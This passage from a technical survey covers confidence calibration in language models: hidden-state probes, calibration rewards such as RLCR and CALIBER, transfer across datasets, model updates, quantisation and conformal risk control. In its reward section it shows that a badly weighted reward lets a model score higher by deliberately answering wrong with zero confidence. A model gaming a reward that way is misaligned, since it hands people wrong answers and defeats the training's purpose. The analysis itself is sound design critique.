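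Both studies cover models up to early 2026. In the test with AI-generated portraits described earlier, the gap between confidence and accuracy differed widely between models tested a month apart, so rankings like these go out of date quickly.

### Two directions in the hidden states

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's hidden states contain a good estimate of its accuracy, and that its stated confidence is poor because the model fails to use this estimate. They studied three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

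One linear probe was trained to predict how often the model answers a question correctly over 50 attempts, using hidden states from a prompt that asks only for a solution. Another was trained to predict the model's stated confidence, using hidden states from a prompt that asks only for a rating. On new questions with Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained 55% and 85% of the variance, respectively. But the cosine between their weights (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

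That number is weaker evidence than it looks. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.04 does mean that the weights have almost nothing in common. But perpendicular weights can still give nearly the same scores. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, two probes with weights $w$ and $v$ have scores with a correlation of

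$$\frac{w^\top\Sigma\,v}{\sqrt{(w^\top\Sigma\,w)(v^\top\Sigma\,v)}}.$$

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. If one probe reads only the first number and another reads only the second, the cosine similarity between their weight vectors is 0, but their scores have a correlation of 0.8.

Miao and Ungar address this with further tests that use the same hidden states for both probes and ten directions each for accuracy and confidence. Removing the accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96–99% of its predictive power, and removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72–96%. The strongest correlation between combinations of the two sets of directions was 0.40, and in most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. Accuracy and confidence are therefore mostly separate in these models, but somewhat related.

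The relation between the confidence and accuracy directions also depends on the prompt. Miao and Ungar computed a second kind of direction, the difference between the average hidden states for high and low values. With the rating-only prompt, the cosine between them rose to 0.26. With a prompt that asks for both a rating and a solution, it fell to −0.63. They call this reasoning contamination and attribute it to the model's problem-solving. But that prompt asks for the rating first, and they report taking hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so written reasoning cannot be the cause, though the instruction to solve the problem may matter.

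If a model's stated confidence has little to do with its accuracy, probes that predict the two will have little in common under almost any explanation, so finding separate directions doesn't explain the mismatch. It also doesn't establish that the model had a usable estimate all along. The accuracy probe learned which direction to read by training on graded answers, and the model didn't have that information when it wrote its rating. Calling this a failure to read out existing knowledge ignores what the labels contributed.

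Miao and Ungar also changed the stated confidence by adding a fixed vector to the hidden states while the model wrote its rating. On mathematics problems, this moved the average confidence of Llama 3.1 8B from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%, depending on the vector's sign and size. They then used the accuracy probe to choose the vector's size for each question, so that the model's stated confidence would roughly match the probe's prediction. The ECE fell from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral 7B and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen.

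The steered rating is in effect the probe's prediction, written out by the model. A user who has the probe can read its score directly, whereas Miao and Ungar averaged 50 steered ratings. They compared each average with the model's accuracy over 50 attempts, so their Brier scores of 0.02 to 0.04 leave out the chance variation in single answers and can't be compared with the others in this section.

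### Rewards for honest confidence

Instead of adding a probe, engineers can train the model itself to state better numbers. In reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, the model usually earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Such a reward gives it no reason to state an accurate confidence. RLCR, one of the methods that lost accuracy in the comparison with CoCal, subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence $s$:

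$$R=y-(s-y)^2.$$

Suppose the answer has a chance $p$ of being correct, given everything the model has written. The expected squared error is

$$p(1-s)^2+(1-p)s^2=(s-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

so the expected reward is

$$p-p(1-p)-(s-p)^2=p^2-(s-p)^2.$$

This is highest at $s=p$, where the model states its true chance of being right. The reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

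The correctness term is essential because, without it, a model could earn more by deliberately answering wrong. A model that honestly reported its chance $p$ of being right would earn $-p(1-p)$ on average, or $-0.24$ when $p$ is 60%. If it instead gave a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, it would earn 0. With the correctness term, the honest attempt earns 0.36 on average and the deliberate mistake still earns 0.

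The weight $\beta$ on the squared error also matters. A model that reports its true chance $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $(1-\beta)p+\beta p^2$, which rises with $p$ everywhere only if $\beta$ is at most 1. At $\beta=2$, this reward is negative for any $p$ between 0 and 50%, so on hard questions the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which gets a reward of 0. RLCR weights correctness and squared error equally, so its $\beta$ is 1, exactly at the limit.

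*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of $2s-s^2$ for a correct answer and $-s^2$ for a wrong one, which is the same formula written out. After training on factual questions, the model's accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%, while its ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and its Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. A constant confidence equal to the accuracy would have had a Brier score of about 0.23, so the model was far worse than this baseline before training and clearly better afterward. The share of its wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

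One of the figures for the untrained model is doubtful. Guo, Gu and colleagues report an overconfidence gap of 0.523 for it. If that gap is average confidence minus accuracy, the ECE cannot be lower than 0.523, because ECE averages the absolute gaps in each bin, and that average is at least as large as the overall gap. The improvement in Brier score does not depend on the doubtful figure.

They also trained a model to write a warning marker while it reasons. A correct response scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong response scored −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If $p$ is the probability that the response is correct, the expected score is $5p-2(1-p)=7p-2$ without the marker and $3.5p$ with it, so using the marker is better when $p$ is below about 57%. The model therefore learns a decision at a fixed cut-off, much like SelectiveNet's selection output. Training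 raised accuracy from 17.7% to 28.5%, but it also raised the share of responses with a proper final answer from 58.9% to 99.9%. If responses without one counted as wrong, accuracy among completed answers was about 30% before training and 29% after, so the gain probably came from completing more answers rather than from better reasoning.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence twice, before it reasons and after it has answered. The target for the first number is the model's success rate over several attempts at the question, and the target for the second is whether the answer it gave is correct.

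They describe training the first number on the single outcome as a mismatch. However, the best value for that number is the same whether the target is the single outcome or the success rate, as it was for P(IK), and the success rate is just less noisy. The choice of target does matter for the second number, which the model gives after answering. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time and the target is the success rate, right and wrong attempts both get a target of 0.6, so training doesn't reward the model for telling them apart.

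Finlay and colleagues used each method to train a 7-billion- and a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Methods marked "lite" are their simplified versions of earlier work. DCPO-lite's target is halfway between the single outcome and the success rate. CALIBER's figures are for its second number.

| Method | When and on what target | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 7B: accuracy | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC | 30B: accuracy |
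|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | no target | 0.211 | 0.502 | 78.9% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 83.3% |
| RLCR | after, single outcome | 0.092 | 0.753 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 | 82.6% |
| COREA-lite | after, success rate | 0.079 | 0.793 | 79.3% | 0.039 | 0.787 | 82.7% |
| CoCA-lite | before, success rate | 0.070 | 0.681 | 80.1% | 0.023 | 0.508 | 82.8% |
| DCPO-lite | after, mixture | 0.059 | 0.780 | 78.9% | 0.027 | 0.811 | 81.7% |
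| CALIBER | both, matched | 0.028 | 0.806 | 78.0% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 81.7% |

The largest difference is between the first row, which used only a correctness reward, and the rest. With that reward, stated confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones no better than chance in the smaller model and barely better in the larger one. Nearly all the calibration rewards raised the AUROC to between 0.68 and 0.81.

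The exception is CoCA-lite on the larger model, with an excellent ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508. Its Brier score was 0.143, and a constant confidence equal to its 82.8% accuracy would have scored 0.142. The model had evidently learned to give about the same confidence every time, like score A in the example of a thousand answers.

The evidence for CALIBER's matched targets is mixed. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the larger model's ECE rose from 0.022 to 0.087, but the smaller model's fell slightly, from 0.028 to 0.024. COREA-lite also ranked answers better than RLCR in the smaller model, although COREA-lite's target is the same for right and wrong attempts at a question. This is possible because much of the ranking is separating easy questions from hard ones. Finlay and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint using the same 1,000 problems they report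 results on, so all the calibration figures in the table are somewhat optimistic.

### How much of the gap training closes

A model trained with a calibration reward has both of the head's advantages, since it learns from graded answers and computes its confidence from its own hidden states. In CALIBER's tests, the untrained confidence number came from the same kind of hidden states but was almost useless for ranking, so access to hidden states was not enough without graded answers to learn from.

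It is harder to determine whether stated confidence, once trained, performs as well as a head. Finlay and colleagues compared only stated confidences. On mathematics, their best AUROCs were about 0.81, close to the 0.80 to 0.84 that Zhang and colleagues' probes reached with an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model. The models and problems differ, so this suggests only that trained stated confidence can come near a head's performance.

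Unlike a head on a frozen model, a calibration reward can also make the answers less accurate. In Finlay and colleagues' tests, RLCR lowered accuracy by 0.3 and 0.7 percentage points compared with the correctness reward alone, and CALIBER lowered it by 0.9 and 1.6. RLCR's 9.9-point deficit against CoCal is much larger, so the loss evidently depends on the model, the problems and the training setup.

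A third option combines a probe with a self-assessment and leaves the answer unchanged. In *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B solve mathematics problems and then write "yes" or "no" for whether it was confident. It wrote "yes" 97.5% of the time, and the probability of "yes" had an AUROC of only 0.665. They trained a probe on graded answers to detect confident mistakes from the hidden state just after the answer. When the probe detected one, the system rescaled the outputs of attention heads in the next four layers before the model wrote "yes" or "no".

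The AUROC rose to 0.903 and the ECE fell from 21.9% to 11.7%. The intervention changed 82.2% of the mistaken "yes" replies to "no", along with 10.8% of the correct ones. The answer was already complete, so the gain came entirely from assessing it better. The hidden state contained much more information about correctness than the model's reply reflected, though Li and colleagues needed labels to extract it. On Gemma 3 4B, the same method raised the AUROC only from 0.768 to 0.817, so the benefit differs considerably between models.

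## When the inputs or the model change

The tests so far mostly used new questions of the kind the head had trained on, answered by the same main model. In use, the main model's accuracy and the kind of input can change, and an engineer might update the main model after fitting the head.

A change in overall accuracy alone harms calibration but not ranking. A change in the kind of input, called a distribution shift, can harm both, because the features the confidence head relies on may no longer correlate with correct answers. Updating the model can also harm both, because the head's weights fit the old model's hidden states.

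### A change in accuracy alone

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from $a$ to $a'$, but the scores keep the same distribution among correct answers, $f_1$, and the same distribution among wrong answers, $f_0$. If the score was calibrated before the change, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)}.$$

Only the factor with $a$ changes, so the score should now read $s'$, where

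$$\frac{s'}{1-s'}=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{a'/(1-a')}{a/(1-a)}.$$

If accuracy falls from 81% to 65%, the odds of a correct answer fall from 4.26 to 1.86, so the odds at every score are multiplied by 0.436. A score of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9, which fall to 3.92, a probability of 0.80. A user who wants a 95% chance of a correct answer now has to set the threshold at 0.978.

The AUROC stays the same because it depends only on $f_1$ and $f_0$. But coverage at a given accuracy target falls, because wrong answers make up a larger share at every score.

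The assumption fails if the head can recognise the harder questions. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, and the head outputs exactly 0.95 and 0.50. Accuracy is 81% when 69% of the questions are easy and 65% when one-third are, but the head is perfectly calibrated in both cases. The formula would wrongly lower 0.95 to 0.89 after this change. An engineer needs some graded answers to the new questions to find out which case applies.

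### Six unseen datasets

Alves and Vermeersch tested their head on 8,724 questions from six datasets that it had not trained on. As in SQuAD, each question came with a passage, but the passages included biomedical texts, film plots and school textbooks. The table shows the model's accuracy, the head's AUROC, and the results of applying a threshold of 0.5 to the head's raw scores.

| Dataset | Accuracy | AUROC | Correct answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers |
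|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test answers | 81% | 0.88 | 76% | 95% |
| BioASQ | 73% | 0.78 | 75% | 85% |
| DROP | 50% | 0.76 | 48% | 75% |
| DuoRC | 60% | 0.82 | 50% | 86% |
| RACE | 50% | 0.82 | about 50% | about 80% |
| RelationExtraction | 82% | 0.90 | 94% | 94% |
| TextbookQA | 62% | 0.82 | 21% | 89% |

The head's average AUROC fell from 0.88 on the original test answers to 0.82 across the six datasets. The head still ranked answers better than the seven other scores on every dataset, and its lead over the token probability was about as large as before (0.09, compared with 0.08 on the original test answers).

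Across the six datasets combined, 88% of the answers accepted at the 0.5 threshold were correct. This is close to the 89% expected if only the model's accuracy had changed, but the match is partly luck. The formula assumes that the shares of correct and wrong answers the head accepts stay the same, and both fell. The head accepted 63% of the correct answers instead of 76% and, by the published figures, about 16% of the wrong ones instead of 18%.

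The assumption fails more clearly within single datasets. On TextbookQA, the head ranked answers fairly well but scored nearly all of them too low, so the old threshold rejected 79% of the correct ones. On RelationExtraction, the same threshold rejected only 6% of correct answers. Recalibrating each dataset separately could correct the scores on both, but a single mapping for all six datasets could not, because the same score corresponds to a different chance of being correct on different datasets.

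At a target of 95% accuracy, coverage fell from 62.1% to 20.7%, even though Alves and Vermeersch chose a new threshold using the new answers. No other score covered more than 0.4%. They write that their data do not separate the effect of lower accuracy from the effect of the changed scores, but their earlier results allow a rough estimate. On the original test answers, the threshold for 97% accuracy accepted 46% of the correct answers and 6% of the wrong ones. If these shares had stayed the same when accuracy fell to 65%, the threshold would have accepted 32% of all answers, and 93% of those would have been correct. Reaching 95% would take a stricter threshold, which would cover less than 32%. Lower accuracy alone would therefore explain at least 30 of the 41 points of lost coverage.

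### Tasks that need different skills

In all six of these datasets, the model has to find an answer in a passage. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested transfer across a wider range of tasks, including trivia, mathematics, common-sense reasoning and judging whether film reviews are positive. They trained linear probes on four models with seven or eight billion parameters, using ten datasets.

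Their best probes read the token where the answer itself ends, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia answers from Mistral 7B Instruct, a probe on that token had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for a probe on the last token of the whole response and 0.75 for the best score based on the model's output probabilities.

When Orgad and colleagues tested their probes on other datasets, most AUROCs stayed above 0.5 but rarely exceeded those of the model's output probabilities, which need no extra training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two sets of common-sense problems. The researchers conclude that models represent correctness in several skill-specific ways rather than a single universal one. This fits the earlier finding that trivia probes did little better than chance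 on grade-school mathematics.

Even these transfer results are somewhat optimistic. Orgad and colleagues used graded answers from the target dataset to choose the layer and token that worked best on it. They also counted a reversed ranking as a success, so an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7. A user without graded answers would not know that the scores needed reversing.

Rankings can reverse when the subject of the questions changes. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) fitted hallucination detectors on questions about scientists and tested them on 849 questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. An existing detector that reads hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, but another existing probe had 0.47 or less, which is below the chance level of 0.5. The paper's own method, which uses perturbations, reached 0.931, so poor transfer is not inevitable.

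Training on the same kind of task does not guarantee transfer either. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes to detect hallucinations on one collection of texts, RAGTruth, and tested them on another, HaluEval. On question answering, their AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.94. On summaries it was only 0.64 to 0.70, a loss of 0.10 to 0.17, although RAGTruth also contains summaries.

How well a probe transfers to new datasets also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares the accuracy of correctness probes with a baseline that always guesses the more common label. For a Llama model, the probe beat this baseline by 18.9 percentage points on the dataset it was fitted to and by 15.2 points on others. For the Gemma and Qwen models, the transferred probes did worse than the baseline on average. However, accuracy was measured at a fixed threshold,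 so a probe could score poorly because all its outputs had shifted, even if it still ranked answers well.

Xiao and colleagues' general predictor, a language model fine-tuned on exam questions, had an AUROC of 0.896 on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions, the same as a predictor trained on trivia. But its calibration was worse, with an ECE of 0.105 compared with 0.023. Its ranking probably held up because it reads the answer and can use its own knowledge to check it, which a small head on another model's hidden states cannot do.

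None of these studies trains a confidence head in one language and tests it in another, so they don't show how well confidence estimates transfer across languages.

### Later turns of a conversation

The inputs can also change within a single conversation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked models factual questions and then sent messages meant to persuade them to change their answers. The models often switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. In 23.7% of the conversations where the token-probability score rose after the message, the model had made this switch.

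MTCal is a probe trained on the average of the frozen model's last hidden states. Its training target is the accuracy of a group of answers with similar token probabilities, calculated separately for each turn. A comparison version, DCal, does not separate the turns. The table shows the ECE for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions.

| Score | First answer | After a persuasive message |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 6.4% | 26.4% |
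| Token probability with Platt scaling | 12.9% | 26.4% |
| Stated confidence | 22.0% | 41.7% |
| DCal | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| MTCal | 5.0% | 2.3% |

DCal and MTCal differ in whether the probe's target combines the turns, and an example shows why this matters. Suppose answers with a token probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time at first and 40% of the time after persuasion, and both cases are equally common. A combined target is 0.6, which is too low for the first answers and too high for the later ones. With a separate target for each turn, the probe can learn 0.8 and 0.4.

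MTCal mainly improved calibration. Over all turns, its Brier score was 0.200, compared with 0.222 for the token probability, so it did much less to separate right answers from wrong ones than the ECE suggests.

A probe trained on trivia conversations stayed nearly as well calibrated on science questions and on another set of factual questions. But all three sets test factual recall, and the persuasive messages all came from the same collection, so this was an easy test of transfer. A different kind of pressure from users could change the result.

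### When the main model is updated

A linear head computes its score from the hidden state $h$, with log-odds $w\cdot h+b$. If an update moves the hidden state by $\Delta$, the log-odds change by $w\cdot\Delta$. When this change is the same for every answer, the ranking of answers stays the same but their confidence scores are wrong. For example, a change of −1 turns 0.90 into 0.77. The ranking can change too if the change in log-odds differs between answers.

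Few studies measure how well a trained probe works after the model is updated, and those described here use probes for other properties, such as whether a request is harmful, rather than correctness heads. They still help show how much an update changes the hidden states.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests. He then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, one instruction-tuned and one distilled by training on a stronger model's reasoning. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

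A rotation can reduce performance so little because the old probe still captures most of the separation between the two groups. If the loss came only from a rotation by angle $\theta$, the probe would keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the distance between them, or 85% at 32°. A confidence head with an AUROC of 0.88 would then fall to about 0.84, assuming the scores of correct and wrong answers are normally distributed and their spread doesn't change. In the distilled models, the harmful-request probes kept 88% to 98% of the distance, more than expected from rotation alone.

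The evidence on reinforcement learning is more limited. Tsatsos found that the available reinforcement-learning checkpoints had hidden states almost identical to those of their base models, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998. These checkpoints therefore could not show whether a probe still works after a model changes substantially.

Probes that classify statements as true or false also transferred well in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025). On statements about cities, inventors, animals and translations, a probe trained on base Mistral 7B was at most 0.16 percentage points less accurate on the instruction-tuned version than a probe trained on that version.

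Other fine-tuning does more damage. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) finds that safety probes mostly survive quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, but often fail after fine-tuning that changes a small set of parameters. The hidden states usually still contained the information, but the old probe's direction no longer matched it. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that standard probes deteriorate after a model is trained to refuse harmful requests. Perhaps this training does more damage because it targets the same distinction that the probes detect.

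Post-training can make information in a model harder for probes to recover. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that in four of six model families, probes for a text's authorship worked less well at the last token after post-training, even when fitted to the updated model. Confidence heads often read the last token, so this could affect them as well.

An update can also change which questions a model gets right, which is a problem for a correctness head but not for the other probes, since a harmful request is still harmful after the update. If fine-tuning teaches a model medicine, a head that still reads the hidden states correctly could score the model's medical answers too low. The good results for other probes may therefore overstate how well correctness heads work after an update.

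Quantisation can change the accuracy too. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), reducing a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 16 to 4 bits raised the ECE of its answer probabilities from 0.182 to 0.332, because its accuracy fell while its confidence did not. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the ECE rose only from 0.240 to 0.284. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) finds mostly small changes in confidence, but drops of 10% or more for some combinations of model and dataset. Engineers can avoid the problem by fitting the head to the version they will deploy, as Alves and Vermeersch did with their 4-bit model.

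### Recalibrating, retraining and refitting

If only the overall accuracy has changed, the odds formula needs just one new number, the accuracy on the new inputs. An estimate from 200 graded answers has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points when the true accuracy is 65%. Because of this error, the corrected value for an old confidence of 0.90 would typically fall between 0.75 and 0.84.

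If the scores have shifted as well, the engineer can fit a new mapping, for example by Platt scaling. Xiao and colleagues recalibrated their exam-trained predictor on 5% of the trivia data, about 700 graded answers, and its ECE fell from 0.105 to 0.031. Recalibration was enough because the predictor still ranked the trivia answers well by how likely they were to be correct.

Training on varied data can also help. Orgad and colleagues suggest it for improving transfer, and it worked for Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) scores on arithmetic. But variety helps only with inputs that resemble something in the training data, and engineers can't collect examples of tasks they don't anticipate.

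The most direct remedy is to refit the head on graded answers from the new inputs or the updated model. Training a small head takes only minutes once the hidden states are saved. Grading the answers often takes more work, especially when no reference answers exist.

Some repairs after a model update require no new labels. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* reports that realigning the new hidden states with the old ones sometimes restores a probe with little effort. The method in *Relative Representations* describes each input by its similarity to a set of reference examples, called anchors, rather than by its raw hidden state. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average loss after refusal training was between 0.1 and 1.2 points. Neither repair provides a correctness head with information about which questions the updated model has learned to answer.

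### Thresholds with a guarantee

Risk control chooses a threshold so that errors stay below a limit, with a guarantee that holds for a finite sample. One version, conformal risk control, limits the share of all answers that the system accepts and gets wrong. The engineer grades $n$ answers and counts, for each threshold $\tau$, the number $k(\tau)$ that are above it and wrong. The system then uses the lowest threshold for which

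$$\frac{k(\tau)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

With $n=999$ and $\alpha=0.03$, the threshold can admit at most 29 wrong answers. The expected share of new answers that are both accepted and wrong is then at most 3%. That share is out of all new answers, so the error rate among accepted answers can be higher. If the system accepts 60% of answers, a share of 3% means that 5% of the accepted ones are wrong.

A different version uses statistical tests to limit the error rate among accepted answers. Suppose a threshold, chosen in advance, accepts 300 calibration answers, and the user wants 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 5%. At most 8 of the 300 can be wrong under a binomial test, even though 5% of 300 is 15. Comparing many thresholds requires a further correction. Conformal abstention applies this general approach to language models that decline to answer some questions.

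Both guarantees require the new answers and the calibration sample to behave as if they came from one source in random order. If accuracy falls from 81% to 65% and nothing else changes, wrong answers rise from 19% to 35%. The share of answers that are both accepted and wrong then rises from 3% to 5.5%, although the certified rate is still 3%. Like calibration, the guarantees hold only on average, not for every kind of question.

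*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested risk control on models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The risk stayed below the 10% limit at every precision because each version was calibrated separately. The result therefore supports recalibrating after quantisation, but not keeping the old threshold. Between 16 and 4 bits, coverage fell by 9.3 percentage points for the Qwen model and 7.7 for the Llama model.

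A poor head can satisfy any of these guarantees by accepting almost no answers. Token probability came close to this on the six unseen datasets, where it reached 95% accuracy only by accepting 0.3% of the answers.

Users also need a way to notice when the inputs change. If reviewers see only the answers below the threshold, they learn nothing about errors above it. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people also check some of the high-confidence answers. If the accuracy fell to 65%, as in the formula, about 11% of the answers accepted at the threshold that used to give 95% accuracy would be wrong. In a random check of 200 accepted answers, reviewers would then find about 22 errors instead of 10.
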